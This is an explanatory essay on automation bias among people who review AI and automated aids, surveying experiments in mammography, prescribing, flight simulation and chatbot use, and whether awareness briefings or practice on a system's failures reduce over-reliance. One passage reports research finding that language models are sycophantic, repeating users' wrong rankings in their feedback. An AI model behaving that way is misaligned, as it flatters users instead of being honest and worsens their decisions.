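# Why one-time awareness training does not manage automation bias, and what continuing AI-system literacy programmes need to contain

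## What is automation bias, and what would training have to change?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself, and so to repeat the aid's errors. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in medicine. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) uses an older definition, in which the aid's cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

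Automation bias is an awkward problem because the aids are often worth having. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a Swedish screening trial with about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and the reading workload fell by 44%. Few hospitals would give up those gains just because the tool is sometimes wrong, so they want staff who use it and still notice when it fails.

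The staff in question are those whose review is meant to catch errors that could cause harm: radiologists reading scans, doctors prescribing drugs, security screeners checking X-ray images of bags, and operators in plant control rooms. The tool gives an answer or no output, and a person makes the decision.

Many organisations prepare these people with awareness training, a session that tells them about automation bias or AI's limits but includes no practice on the tool's errors and no later follow-up. In a short version described in Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on flight-simulation experiments with students, the instructor told trainees that people over-rely on automated aids, explained the two kinds of error that result, and instructed them to verify every directive. A more recent version consists of five three-minute videos that explain AI and contrast good with problematic uses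 of ChatGPT. According to *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), the videos raised viewers' knowledge of AI and their confidence in their own ability. Neither version is enough for AI-system literacy, which is the knowledge and skill to judge, check and override the particular system one works with.

### Terms

A commission error happens when someone follows an aid's wrong recommendation even though other available information contradicts it. Lyell and colleagues tested for such errors by having 120 medical students near the end of their degrees prescribe drugs for fictional patients on a simulated system. When the software falsely warned about a safe medicine, the students left it out in 64% of scenarios, compared with 7% when the software gave no alerts. The students had access to a standard drug reference and had been instructed to always double-check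 against it.

An omission error occurs when someone misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. Each of Lyell's scenarios also contained one dangerous prescription. The students missed it 49% of the time without any software and 8% of the time with correct alerts. When the software checked for errors but failed to flag this one, they missed it 78% of the time, which was worse than having no software.

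Complacency means checking an automated function less than its known fallibility warrants, whether or not an error results. A control-room operator who should compare the alarm system with the underlying gauges every ten minutes, but does so only once an hour after months without a fault, is complacent even if nothing goes wrong. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, finds that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for attention, and that it affects experts as well as novices. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that clinicians are least likely to catch errors when a system has been generally reliable or when they are at the end of a shift.

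Appropriate reliance means accepting the aid's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A radiologist who accepts the software's mark on a real aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) and dismisses its mark on a harmless variant of the vessel has relied on it appropriately both times. Under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right, as when a baggage screener, tired of false alarms, clears a bag the software correctly flagged. Courses on automation bias contain little about under-reliance, though they can cause it.

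### The mammography experiment

In the best-known measurement of automation bias among medical specialists, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with the help of a purported AI system. For each mammogram, the system suggested a category from BI-RADS, the standard scheme for classifying breast findings. The category is not a diagnosis, but doctors use it to decide what happens next to the patient. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

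| Readers | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, all three groups read about 80% of cases correctly. When they were wrong, inexperienced readers got between two and three of the 12 cases right on average, and very experienced readers between five and six. The very experienced readers had practised for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Experience helped, but even these readers got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

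The AI was simulated, but the radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a newly developed product, so the experiment measures how they respond to advice they believe comes from an AI. Sánchez adds that 12 errors in 40 cases is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use and that no patient depended on the readings. The figure for the very experienced group rests on only five people and 60 readings. The comparison is between cases with right and wrong suggestions, without a baseline of unaided readings. Radiologists would have misjudged some of those 12 mammograms without any help, so not all of the drop from 80% can be attributed to automation bias.

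A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, does include an unaided comparison, with nine readers judging 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. This suggests that experience protects readers more than the mammography result did, but with so few readers, the two studies hardly contradict each other.

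Both experiments concern commission errors. For omission errors, Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in the British National Health Service. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% when they read alone and 39% when they read with the AI. The test set contained far more errors than a normal day's work, so the exact size of this drop, like that of the drop Dratsch and colleagues found, cannot be assumed to apply in practice. But the direction is the same, and when the AI fails to mark a cancer, the reader has no suggestion to question.

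The evidence is also uneven across professions. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a set of guidelines for sonographers, cites similar experiments in chest radiography and pathology but notes that nobody has yet tested sonographers with deliberately wrong suggestions during live scanning.

### Four things a course can change

Suppose a hospital sends its mammography readers to a session on automation bias and then wants to know whether it worked. "Worked" could mean at least four things.

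After training, people who read medical images with software may be able to define automation bias and say which kinds of image the software handles badly. They may trust the software less or feel more responsible for the final decision. They may also check differently, for instance by going over the whole image before they open the software's marks. Finally, they may catch more of the software's errors, which is the only one of these changes that protects patients.

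A quiz measures knowledge. Readers who are asked "what should you do if the AI is wrong?" already know that there is an error, but in their daily worklist they have to notice it themselves, which is the hard part. A satisfaction score measures attitude, mostly toward the course rather than the tool. Neither tests whether a person notices when the tool is wrong.

Evaluations of AI training rarely measure behaviour at work. *Curriculum Frameworks and Educational Programs in AI*, a review of AI teaching for doctors and medical students, sorted results by the Kirkpatrick model, a common scheme whose levels are learners' reactions, learning (knowledge, attitude and skill), behaviour, and results for the organisation or its patients. Of the 19 papers in the review, six reported any evaluation. Two of those measured only satisfaction, four measured changes in attitude, knowledge or skill, and none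 measured behaviour at work or effects on patients. Outside medicine, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* that the case for training teachers in AI literacy also rests largely on self-reports, knowledge tests and interviews. They trained 87 educators, partly in evaluating AI output, and then examined how the educators tested the chatbots they had built. The educators tested routine use but left 74% of users' adversarial behaviour (attempts to make the bot misbehave) untested, which a quiz would probably not have shown.

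Knowledge and attitude do not reliably carry over into behaviour. In Skitka's flight-simulation experiments, 40 students watched gauges and a map while an automated monitor prompted them to act. The experimenter told them that the monitor could be wrong and that the gauges never were. Afterwards all 40 remembered that the gauges were accurate, and all but three remembered that the monitor was not fully reliable. They even underestimated the accuracy of its directives, putting it at 82% on average when the true figure was 94%. Yet although they would have passed a quiz on the monitor's limits, they followed an average of 3.92 of the six directives that the gauges or the map contradicted.

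Checking more information does not guarantee that people will catch more errors. Lyell and colleagues cite human-factors experiments in which some people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". An auditor reviewing their mouse clicks or viewing times would have rated them as careful.

A hospital that counts "errors caught" should score the decision that reaches the patient. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which radiology residents gave both a BI-RADS category and a plan for the patient while seeing a wrong AI risk estimate. In 19.4% of the cases where the resident had the category right, the plan still followed the AI's error. A hospital that scored only the category would have counted these cases as successes. To score the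 decision, the hospital has to know which outputs were wrong, for example by placing seeded errors (known wrong outputs) in the work.

### Why wrong rejections count as well

A course can also help reviewers catch more errors but make the overall result worse. Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no answers and is right in 90 of 100 cases. Reviewer A accepts every answer. Reviewer B, made suspicious by a course, catches 5 of the 10 errors but wrongly rejects 9 of the 90 correct answers. B ends up with 14 wrong results, compared with A's 10.

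| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct outputs accepted | 90 | 81 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 0 | 9 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 10 | 5 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 0 | 5 |
| Cases decided correctly | 90 | 86 |

Reviewer B looks better than a reviewer who adds nothing to the tool if an evaluation counts only caught errors (five against zero), but worse if it counts only correct decisions (four fewer). Which reviewer a hospital should prefer depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. B accepts five fewer errors but makes nine wrong rejections, so B is the better reviewer if an accepted error does more than 1.8 times the harm of a wrong rejection. That could easily be true in cancer screening, where an accepted error may be a missed tumour and a wrong rejection an unnecessary recall. The hospital can only judge this if it has counted both kinds of mistake.

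B's suspicion becomes harder to justify as tools improve. If the tool is right in 99 cases of 100, and B still catches half of the errors and rejects a tenth of the correct outputs, B scores about 90 and A scores 99. An accepted error would then have to be about 20 times as harmful as a wrong rejection to justify B's suspicion.

It is easy to find experiments in which reviewers perform worse than the tool they are reviewing. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 lay people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right in 75% of cases. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. They decided between 62% and 67% of cases correctly, depending on the display, but would have reached 75% by accepting all the advice. Because the participants were not professionals and nobody's safety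 was at stake, these percentages are weak evidence of how radiologists would perform.

In the same experiment, people shifted in the opposite direction from Reviewer B. When the display added separate verdicts from the photographs and from the technical data, people accepted correct advice more often (74.7% of the time, up from 69.8%) and overrode wrong advice less often (35.8%, down from 41.9%). Overall accuracy rose by about two points, a difference too small for the experiment to establish. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed that the change made people worse at catching errors.

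There is evidence that training can produce a Reviewer B. According to *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), earlier courses that taught people to spot AI-generated faces by their visual flaws improved the detection of fakes but consistently lowered accuracy on real photographs. Judging a photograph differs from judging a tool's advice, but the mistake is similar, since people learn to say "wrong" more often without getting equally better at knowing when to say it.

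Researchers do not always measure both kinds of error. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on people who decide with AI advice. Thirteen measured how often people accepted wrong advice, and only eight measured how often they rejected correct advice. They also warn that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on a tool appropriately. Agreement is ambiguous too, because a radiologist who agrees with a correct suggestion may have followed it or may have reached the same answer alone. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments asked people for their own answer before showing them the AI's.

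## Does teaching people about the problem stop them following wrong advice?

Teaching people about automation bias can make them follow wrong advice less often, but nothing in the experiments suggests that it stops them. The best result comes from a flight simulator, where students who had just been briefed followed about a third fewer wrong instructions than students who had not. They were no better, however, at noticing problems that the automation failed to announce. Short lessons about chatbots have had mixed results, and one mainly made pupils reject correct advice. The trials with doctors are harder to interpret because every doctor took the training, so there was no untrained group for comparison.

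### A briefing before a simulated flight

Skitka's report to NASA contains the most direct test. The researchers recruited 144 students for four simulated flights, with 48 flying alone and 96 in pairs. The set-up was the same as in Skitka's other experiment, with gauges, a map and an automated monitor. The pilot also had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, which took constant attention. The monitor gave six wrong directives, such as a warning about a gauge that was in its normal range, and failed to announce six events that needed a response.

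All the students were again told that the monitor could be wrong but the gauges and the map could not. One group was also told that they could check the monitor's directives against the instruments, and another group that they must. A third group received the short awareness training described earlier, which included an order to check every directive and advice to keep watching the instruments even when the monitor is silent. The students practised for five minutes before the flights.

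| What the students heard | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They could check the monitor | 3.84 | 64% |
| They must check the monitor | 3.31 | 55% |
| People over-rely on aids, and they must check | 2.59 | 43% |

The few-minute briefing on automation bias cut commission errors by about a third compared with ordinary instruction. But the students who had just been briefed still followed more than two in five of the wrong directives, even though they had accurate gauges in front of them.

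The briefing had no detectable effect on omission errors, even though it advised students to keep watching when the monitor was silent. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and the three groups did not differ significantly. They had plenty of room to improve, since students who worked without a monitor in Skitka's other experiment missed only 0.18 of six such events, while those with a monitor missed 2.44.

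A likely reason is that a wrong directive gives people something to check. A student who remembers the briefing can look at the gauge when a message appears. Without a message, she has to remember to keep checking while she is busy with the joystick.

This difference would matter in a hospital. Suppose software for reading scans makes 100 errors in a year, 50 false marks and 50 missed findings, and the staff behave exactly as these students did. The briefing would reduce the number of false marks they act on from 32 to about 22, but they would still overlook about 15 of the findings the software missed. Real radiologists will have different rates, but the pattern is worrying because the briefing reduces only the less harmful kind of error. Acting on a false mark usually leads to an unnecessary recall, while an overlooked finding may be a tumour.

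The experiment cannot rule out a small reduction in omission errors. With about 32 crews in each group, it would probably have detected a reduction as large as the one in commission errors, but it could easily have missed one of half an error per person.

It is also unclear which part of the briefing helped. The third group learned about the bias and was ordered to check every directive, so the fair comparison is with the group that received only the order. Skitka reports that the briefed group did significantly better than both of the others. The published averages and spreads support this well for the comparison with ordinary instruction, but less well for the comparison with the order alone, where the difference was 0.72 errors. By a simple calculation from those figures, a gap that size would appear about one time in seven even if explaining the bias added nothing. The briefing as a whole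 worked, but the experiment is weak evidence that explaining the bias helped.

In Skitka's experiment with and without the monitor, students who felt that it took over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map made more omission errors (correlation 0.44) and more commission errors (correlation 0.66). Telling people that they will lean on these aids, as others do, may restore some of their sense of responsibility in a way that telling them to "always check" does not. This is speculative, because the correlations come from 39 people who answered the questions after the flights, and students who had relied heavily on the monitor may just have been describing what they had done.

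Orders and reminders did little on their own. Half of the students in the training experiment saw the word "Verify" attached to every directive, and they made as many errors as the other half. The medical students in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues had been told always to double-check, but they still followed most of the false warnings. Emailing staff after an incident to remind them to verify AI output is therefore unlikely to help much.

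Skitka counted only omission and commission errors, so the briefed students may also have ignored more of the monitor's correct directives. Reviewer B fails in this way, catching more errors but also rejecting good advice. The flights also came immediately after the briefing, so a one-third drop in errors within the hour is weak evidence of how well a radiologist will read scans three months after a training day.

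### Pilots and pairs

University students in a simulator do not represent professional pilots well, so the researchers ran a parallel study with pilots at NASA's Ames Research Center. According to Skitka, automation bias remained a problem for those crews too. Professional experience did not remove the bias, but this finding does not show whether the pilots gained as much from a briefing as the students did. Because all of the pilots flew in pairs, the study also could not show whether having a colleague makes a difference.

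In the student experiment, pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as people working alone. The instructor had told both members of each pair that they were responsible for monitoring, but the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to do, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. A second person with nothing else to do might have caught more errors. In practice, second checkers usually have other work, so a hospital should be wary of assuming that a colleague will catch the errors people still make after a briefing.

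### Is it true that training cannot prevent the bias?

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. But *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), the journal version of the student experiment, reported that training about the bias "successfully reduced" commission errors.

The two statements are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate". The briefed students still followed 43% of the wrong directives, and their omission errors did not measurably change, so training did not eliminate the bias. But the verdict is misleading if readers think it means training has no effect. A fall from 64% to 43% would be well worth having in a prescribing system, provided it lasted and doctors did not start to ignore correct warnings.

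The verdict is also broader than this experiment can support. Skitka tested a spoken briefing, so the experiment cannot show that other kinds of training would fail too, such as a course in which people practise on the tool's own failures or a lesson that staff repeat every few months. It is closer to what Skitka found to say that a briefing reduces commission errors for a short time and has no proven effect on omission errors.

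### Short lessons about chatbots

Much of today's AI training is about large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their answers are harder to check than those of Skitka's monitor. Her students could look at a gauge that was always right, but a person who doubts a chatbot's reasoning often has to work out the answer themselves.

Puppart and Aru (2025) tested a lesson of the kind an organisation might put on its intranet (*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*). They randomly assigned 36 final-year pupils from Estonian high schools to read one of two texts. The control text introduced ChatGPT and its strengths. The longer text added an explanation of how the model predicts the next piece of text, a section on its limits and risks, screenshots of real mistakes, and tips for using it wisely. Pupils spent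 about four minutes on the longer text and about one minute on the control text.

The pupils then worked through eight mathematical puzzles. For each one, they saw a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer and decided whether to use it or choose from four other answers. Four of ChatGPT's eight answers were wrong.

| | Short introduction | Introduction and lesson |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted wrong advice | 55.9% | 48.7% |
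| Rejected correct advice | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Made the right choice about the advice | 62.5% | 57.2% |

The last row follows from the other two, since half of the advice was right and half wrong. Pupils who read the lesson accepted slightly less wrong advice, but the difference could easily be due to chance. They also rejected almost twice as much correct advice, a statistically significant difference. Overall, they became worse at deciding when to use ChatGPT.

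A sample of 36 pupils is too small to show that such lessons have no effect on over-reliance. The result is consistent with anything from a fall of about 27 percentage points in the acceptance of wrong advice to a rise of about 13. Skitka's briefing produced a fall of 21 points, which is within that range, so the two experiments do not contradict each other. The rise in rejected correct advice is better supported, but it also comes from a single small sample.

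Puppart and Aru found the rise in rejections hard to explain. They considered a general aversion to ChatGPT, in which people who see a machine err then avoid it even when it is right. They doubted this explanation because an aversion should also have reduced acceptance of wrong advice. Acceptance of wrong advice did fall by seven points, though the sample was too small to tell whether the fall was real. A general aversion seems a better explanation than they allow.

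The timing data are consistent with this. Pupils who spent longer on wrong advice accepted it less often, which Puppart and Aru take as evidence that over-reliance comes from fast thinking. However, pupils who spent longer on correct advice also rejected it more often. The lesson did not make pupils take longer over their decisions.

Even when pupils rejected wrong advice, they usually did not find the right answer. They rejected it 69 times but then solved the puzzle only 22 times (32%), when guessing among the four remaining answers would have given 25%. In one puzzle about two inaccurate clocks, 18 pupils rejected ChatGPT's answer, but only one of them found the right one. A warning can make people doubt an answer, but it does not teach them to find a better one. A patient does not benefit if a doctor rejects the software's wrong diagnosis and then makes another wrong one.

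Puppart and Aru excluded five pupils because they had clicked through the lesson in under 30 seconds. This was sensible in a test of how the text affects people who read it. An employer cannot exclude staff who click through an online course in the same way, and they will return to work with a completion certificate.

Other short texts have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin, in which a brief warning that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data significantly reduced over-reliance. They also cite Morrill and Noetel, who found in 2023 that a five-minute text on AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Chiang and Yin's warning told people when to be suspicious, which may be why it worked where a general list of limits did not. "This software often misses small tumours in dense tissue" is more useful to a radiologist than "AI can make mistakes". But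 Morrill and Noetel's text was general and also worked, so specificity cannot be the whole explanation.

Surveys are weaker evidence for training than they seem. Puppart and Aru describe a finding by Jacobs and colleagues that clinicians with no familiarity with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment in line with the AI's recommendation as those who called themselves extremely familiar. This does not show that a course would make the first group behave like the second, because people who are extremely familiar with machine learning differ from their colleagues in many other ways, and most of them did not gain that familiarity from an afternoon's training. The AI's recommendation may also be right, so choosing it more often does not necessarily mean making more errors.

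Simply urging people to be sceptical looks like a bad idea. TRR 318, a research centre at Paderborn University, summarises two experiments by its members Peters and Scharlau in which people classified images with advice from an AI. The researchers lowered the quality of the advice as the experiment went on, which gave participants good reason to become more suspicious. Even so, a call for scepticism did not improve performance and tended to make it worse. Training that encourages suspicion may therefore do harm, because people who cannot tell good advice from bad can only be suspicious of both.

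### A workshop with better results

A longer and more practical lesson had more encouraging effects. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop on language models for pupils at a French middle school. The pupils heard how the models produce text and why fluent answers can be wrong, and discussed common faults in the models' responses. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary.

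Two days later, these pupils and others who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half of the prompts left out information that the chatbot needed, and the pupils did not know this.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |

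Pupils who attended the workshop accepted fewer of the bad prompts and asked twice as many follow-up questions when they did accept one. Their judgements of whether the chatbot's answers were correct also matched the quality of the prompt more closely, and their final scores were modestly higher. These changes in behaviour were still present after two days, which is more than Skitka's experiment could show.

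It is less certain that the pupils became more selective. They seemed to reject bad prompts more often without rejecting many more good ones, which is what a course should achieve. But a direct test of whether the workshop affected the two kinds of prompt differently was not statistically significant, so the pupils may instead have become a little more critical of every prompt.

The study provides evidence that teaching has an effect, but less evidence about automation bias than its title suggests. An incomplete prompt is a problem with the user's question, but a reviewer has to notice when the system's answer is wrong. A pupil who asks a follow-up question may get a better answer or another well-worded but wrong one. Clerc and colleagues did not plant wrong advice and count how often pupils accepted it, and they left checking facts against outside sources out of the workshop.

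The comparison also has problems. The school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed from the start. The final sample had 116 pupils, 76 with the workshop and 40 without. Another 27 attended the workshop but missed the test, and 19 pupils did not finish all the problems. If the absent pupils were on average less motivated than the others, their absence would have made the workshop look more effective than it was.

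The workshop also went beyond awareness training in the strict sense, because the pupils practised judging the machine's output and deciding what to do about it, on exercises that differed from the later test. Its advantage over a four-minute text may come from the practice, the two-hour length, the presence of a teacher or the easier outcome, and the study does not separate these effects. An employer therefore cannot reasonably cite this workshop as support for a slide presentation.

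A course can also help by changing what people ask. Language models tend to be sycophantic, meaning they align with a user's beliefs even when those are wrong. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) found that when people gave a chatbot incorrect rankings, it carried their mistakes into its feedback. The feedback became worse, and so did the people's final answers.

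Instruction in AI literacy and prompting improved the AI's advice by reducing direct copying of users' wrong rankings, but some user errors still affected it. This lesson is useful to a doctor who types "I think this is pneumonia, do you agree?", because she can learn to ask a more neutral question. It does not help a radiologist whose software marks images without asking for her opinion. When an AI repeats a doctor's mistake, she is worse off than if it had made a strange suggestion, because its agreement gives her no reason to look again.

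### Doctors with 20 hours of training

The experiments with students and pupils compare people who had a lesson with people who did not. The trials with doctors have more relevant participants and a longer course, but they lack this comparison.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues studied 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Few hospitals offer training this thorough. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual reference sources. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the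 six cases.

Three assessors, who did not know which group each physician was in, scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning on the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. The group with sound advice scored 84.9% on average and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the physicians' first choice of diagnosis, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

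The averages probably understate the effect of the wrong advice. If they cover all six patients, and both groups did equally well on the three with sound advice, then the whole difference came from the other three, where it would be about 28 points. Using ChatGPT was also optional, and physicians who never opened a recommendation could not be misled by it. According to a summary of the trial in NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it.

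The trial cannot show whether the 20 hours of training worked, because both groups had taken the course. Without the course, the difference between them might have been 5, 14 or 30 points. To measure the training's effect, the researchers would also have needed untrained physicians who faced the same flawed recommendations.

The size of the difference also reflects more than automation bias. The comparison group had correct advice, which presumably helped, rather than working alone. The group with flawed advice lost that help and may also have been misled, and the trial measures the two effects together.

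Suppose physicians scored 85% on the three affected cases with correct advice and 57% with wrong advice, a gap of 28 points. If they would have scored 70% without any advice, the loss of correct advice accounts for 15 of those points and harm from wrong advice for 13. If they would have scored 57%, the wrong advice failed to help but did no harm. The second possibility seems unlikely, since plausible errors from a trusted source usually mislead somebody. But Qazi and colleagues attribute the whole fall in performance to automation bias, which their design does not justify. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues has the same weakness.

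The same group's trial of 60 physicians, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, includes a comparison that the smaller trial lacks. Some of the trained physicians worked with a language model and others without one, so the trial can test whether access to the tool helps doctors who have taken a course. Using the unaided scores as a baseline for the smaller trial would be risky, because the participants were different people. As in the smaller trial, all of the physicians had been trained, so a good result for the group with the language model would be evidence for the tool, or for the tool combined with the course, but not for the course alone.

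Physicians who had spent 20 hours on the subject, including the critical evaluation of AI output, still let some wrong recommendations influence their diagnoses, unless the whole difference came from losing the tool's help. A hospital manager therefore cannot treat a certificate from such a course as evidence that its holder will catch the tool's errors. Neither trial shows whether the holder catches more of them than before the course.

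### Are experts on real cases less vulnerable?

A sceptic could object that students and pupils have little knowledge of the task and nothing to lose, whereas a consultant radiologist has read tens of thousands of images and will have to answer for a missed cancer. If experts doing their own job show a weaker bias, laboratory results exaggerate both the danger and the failure of training.

Some evidence supports the objection. In both the mammography experiment and the small aneurysm study, very experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones. Outside medicine, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors' decisions about tutoring with those of people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. When the AI gave only its verdict and was wrong, tutors answered wrongly 66.0% of the time and the Prolific participants 75.5%.

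The tutors may have done better because they were less easily swayed by the AI, not because they knew more about the task. Without suggestions from the AI, the two groups did not differ significantly. They also did not differ significantly when the AI explained its reasoning without highlighting anything, so a persuasive explanation may sway experts too.

These studies show that expertise reduces the bias, but often only modestly. The tutors were still wrong in two thirds of the cases where the AI gave misleading advice, although they would have made some of those mistakes anyway. The very experienced mammography readers got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Skitka's pilots were also professionals doing a task that resembled their work. Only the aneurysm study, which was very small, supports the idea that experts are immune. In that study, the AI's false marks made no difference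 to the very experienced readers' results.

People could also follow wrong advice more often at work than in experiments, because laboratory tools fail far more often than most tools in use. ChatGPT was wrong in half of the Estonian puzzles, and half of the Pakistani cases came with flawed recommendations. Participants who meet an error every few minutes have more reason to stay alert than a radiologist whose software is right for weeks on end. Responsibility for real patients makes people more careful, however, and laboratory experiments cannot show which effect is stronger.

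Even if the sceptic is right about the size of the problem, that would not show that awareness training works. If experts have a weaker bias, a course has less to correct in them, but the problem remains among less experienced staff, who follow wrong advice more often and do much of the routine reviewing in many hospitals.

How much a warning helps may depend on whether people can find the right answer without the advice. The Estonian pupils who rejected wrong advice rarely found the right answer, because the puzzles were hard for them. An experienced radiologist who distrusts a mark on a scan can read the scan herself, so her suspicion is much more likely to help the patient than that of a trainee, who may have no better reading to offer. Awareness training might therefore do more for experienced staff than for beginners, even though beginners are more easily misled. Researchers could test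 this by giving both groups the same briefing and comparing their later decisions when the advice is wrong and when it is right.

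## Does practice on the system's own failures work better than a warning?

Practice on a system's failures works better than a warning, at least for the kind of failure people have practised on. In the clearest experiment, 80% of the students who had only heard a warning overlooked the first fault that the alarm failed to signal, compared with 18% of those who had met two such failures in training. But the same practice did not stop students from following a wrong diagnosis. Most of this evidence comes from small groups of students tested within hours of training, and newer experiments with AI have had mixed results.

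In failure-exposure training, people encounter the tool's real or simulated errors and get feedback. This differs from just spending time with the tool. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that complacency "cannot be overcome with simple practice", which makes sense because people who spend hours with a reliable tool mostly learn that it works.

### A life-support system with a fallible assistant

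Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran a series of experiments with a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Five subsystems automatically keep the cabin's oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions within range. Occasionally a part such as a valve or sensor breaks, and the operator has to find the cause and send the right repair order.

An automated aid raises an alarm when something breaks and displays a diagnosis with a list of steps for dealing with the fault. If the aid fails to raise an alarm, the operator can make an omission error. A wrong diagnosis can lead to a commission error. Tank levels, flow rates and graphs give the operator enough information to avoid both.

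The simulation hides these readings until the operator clicks on them, and hides them again after ten seconds. Because the computer logs every click, the researchers know which readings the operator checked before accepting a diagnosis, and how often the operator checked readings when there was no alarm. Two side tasks keep the operator busy: recording a reading every minute and clicking on a symbol as soon as it appears.

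In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey used the simulation to compare a warning with practice. They recruited 24 engineering students and later excluded one who had not followed the instructions. On the first day, the students spent four hours learning to find and fix faults by hand. On the second day, they learned to work with the aid, and the experimenter warned them all that it could fail and told them to cross-check it.

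This training included ten faults. The aid handled all ten correctly for half of the students but failed to announce two of them for the other half. These students wrote down every fault they noticed, and after each 20-minute unit the experimenter told them how well they had done.

The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, failed to announce the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

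| | Warning only | Warning and practice on missed faults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overlooked the first unannounced fault | 80% | 18.2% |
| Overlooked the second unannounced fault | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The practised students also checked more when the aid was silent, opening about 19 readings a minute in the two minutes before a fault, compared with about 14 for the students who had only heard the warning. Skitka's briefing had no detectable effect on omission errors, so this extra checking is the first sign that any training reduces them.

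By the second unannounced fault, the warned students had improved enough that the difference between the groups had almost disappeared. They apparently learned as much from one failure during the test as the others had from two in training. Practice is therefore valuable because the first failure happens in training, where it harms nobody. This matters more in a hospital, because a radiologist who overlooks an unmarked tumour may not find out for years, whereas an unattended fault in the simulation eventually pushes a reading out of its range.

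The percentages correspond to 8 of 10 students in one group and 2 of 11 in the other. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size is very uncertain. By a rough calculation, the result is consistent with a benefit of 20 to 80 percentage points.

### Practice on one failure did not protect against the other

About three quarters of the students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, and practice on faults the aid had missed made no visible difference. Before the aid made its first mistake in the test, both groups had opened about 60% of the readings needed to check its diagnoses. Every diagnosis the practised students saw in training had been correct. They had learned to watch the readings when the aid reported no fault, but had not learned to doubt the diagnoses it displayed.

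Students who checked more were less likely to be misled. Those who rejected the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings on the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. But about a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading that disproved it.

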